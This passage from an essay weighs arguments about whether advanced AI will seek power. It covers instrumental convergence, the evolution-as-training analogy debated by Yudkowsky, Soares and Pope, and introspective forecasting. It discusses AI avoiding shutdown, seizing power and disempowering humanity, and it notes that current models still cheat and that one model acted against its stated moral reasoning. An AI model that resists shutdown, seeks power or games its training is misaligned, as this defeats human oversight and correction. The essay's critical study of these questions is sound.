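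Dreamland is a serious problem for the counting argument, but not for Omohundro's example of the chess robot. There are no chess games in Dreamland, so the robot would avoid it for the same reason that it avoids the off switch. The argument that an AI would avoid being switched off is strongest when we know the AI's goal and can check that staying on would serve it.

Even then, something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

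- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would seek it.
- They would seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Someone who could use more money may still refuse to rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

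These examples come from human life, so a defender of the argument might accuse the critics of projection too. But they are legitimate counterexamples, because one case is enough to show that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. They don't show that an AI will have scruples. Thorstad's case for that relies partly on language models' grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

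This is good evidence that the model understood what a person would find wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a model would do, as Claude Opus 5's behaviour with the protein designs showed.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what follows if an agent's desires are random. Gallow finds that a rational agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close some off, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth", but doubts how much it helps with prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how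 much power they give.

The argument, as Omohundro and Bostrom state it, is therefore not anthropomorphic. Its weakness is that it applies only to an agent with far-reaching goals and few competing concerns, and it includes no reason to expect training to produce one.

### Evolution as a model of training

Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply such a reason in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by comparing training with natural selection. Selection favored reproductive success alone for a very long time, but it produced people who enjoy sex and sweet food, and who then invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Few people try to have as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce machines whose wants are just as loosely connected to what their developers scored them on.

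People can make this comparison without imagining being an AI, but they still need a causal reason to expect the two processes to match. The AI researcher Quintin Pope had already argued in 2023, in reply to earlier versions of the comparison, that the match is poor.

Pope's main objection is that evolution and training adjust different things. Selection changes genes, which build a brain with some innate reactions, such as liking sugar, and ways of learning from them. A person then acquires most of her particular wants during her life. Training adjusts the network that makes the decisions, so Pope thinks it has more in common with a person's learning than with the evolution of her genes. Someone who tastes ice cream and enjoys it comes to want ice cream, which is roughly what her brain's reward system reinforced.

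In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Yudkowsky used human evolution as a real case in which intense optimisation for one simple criterion failed to produce minds that want it. His claim doesn't require evolution and AI training to work alike in detail, because the case stands whatever the mechanism. Pope's objection matters more when someone uses evolution to estimate how far what a trained model wants will differ from what it was trained for.

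Pope's preferred comparison also needs defending. It again uses the human brain as the model, though it relies on how brains learn rather than on introspection. Brains and networks both adjust many connections in response to results, which is some reason to expect them to be similar. But a child also has innate reactions to other people that no developer has put into a network.

They also disagree about what the ice cream example shows. Yudkowsky treats humans as a system that selection trained in one environment and that now behaves differently in another. Pope answers that no individual moved from one environment to the other. A modern person grew up with ice cream and learned to like it, so she and a prehistoric hunter are more like two models with different training than one model in two situations. This is true of her learned wants, but her taste for sugar came from the older environment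 and no longer serves reproduction as well as it did.

Another difference is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them want it. A language model has read a great deal about what its developers want before they begin to reward it, which could make it easier to train the model to share their aims. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a machine can understand an aim without adopting it, which is also the weak point in Pinker's argument about paper clips.

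Developers can also choose the training data, test the result and start again, whereas natural selection involves no planning. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* concludes that AI development resembles animal domestication, because people decide which systems to develop and release, and they mostly prefer friendly ones. Yudkowsky and Soares stress instead that developers grow these systems without understanding the numbers inside them. Dog breeders don't understand dogs' brains either, but they have had many generations of dogs to learn from, and dogs are less intelligent than people.

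### When a comparison is informative

Analogies with evolution, childhood and domestication lead to different predictions about AI, so someone could choose the analogy whose conclusion they like. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how to avoid this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008.

Hanson had forecast the effects of AI from the history of economic growth. Growth sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and he thought machine intelligence might bring another such jump, spread across the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI that improved its own design might leave everyone else behind. He objected that farming and industry didn't share the causes that would matter for such an AI. He argued that past cases are a good guide when the new one comes about in the same way. For example, a student can estimate when she will finish her thesis from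 how long other students took, because theses get written in much the same way each time.

Hanson replied that he was using an abstraction rather than an analogy. An abstraction ignores most details and keeps the few that matter for a given purpose. For instance, to work out how hard a hammer will hit, one needs the weight of its head but not its colour. Since anyone can invent an abstraction that supports the conclusion they want, Hanson preferred those that people had already tested on many familiar cases.

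Their standards are compatible, and together they help with the dispute about evolution. One abstraction is that a process that scores results may produce a system that follows something that merely accompanied success. Many cases with quite different mechanisms support this, including sea turtles that crawl towards streetlights and evolved networks that ate every second object. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. That agent was a trained network, so the example doesn't depend on any comparison with evolution.

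A stronger claim is that a very capable AI's goals will be as far from what it was trained to do as human goals are from reproduction. Humans are the only observed case of this at a human level of intelligence, and the differences Pope points out are directly relevant to whether AI training would repeat it. Thorstad adds that the agents in the known laboratory cases were very simple, and that broader training should make such mistakes rarer. He may be right, but recent language models still cheat, so broad training hasn't removed the problem.

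Reasoning about AI from evolution is safer than reasoning from oneself, mainly because other people can examine the analogy. Pope could list the differences between evolution and AI and argue about each. A person who says she would want power in the machine's place gives critics much less to check.

### What remains of the forecasts

The argument against introspection supports neither Pinker nor Yudkowsky. In an example with invented numbers, two people have the same evidence about training, tests and incentives, which alone would justify a 10% chance that some future AI will try to seize power. One imagines being the AI, feels the appeal of power, and treats that feeling as evidence that quadruples the odds, so her estimate rises to about 31%. The other feels only goodwill when he imagines being the AI. He treats this as equally strong evidence against a seizure, and his estimate falls to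 about 3%.

If neither forecaster has an independent reason to expect the AI to resemble them, both should go back to 10%, the estimate based only on the other evidence. This lowers the fearful forecast and raises the hopeful one. If the other evidence had supported 1% or 90%, they should have gone back to that instead.
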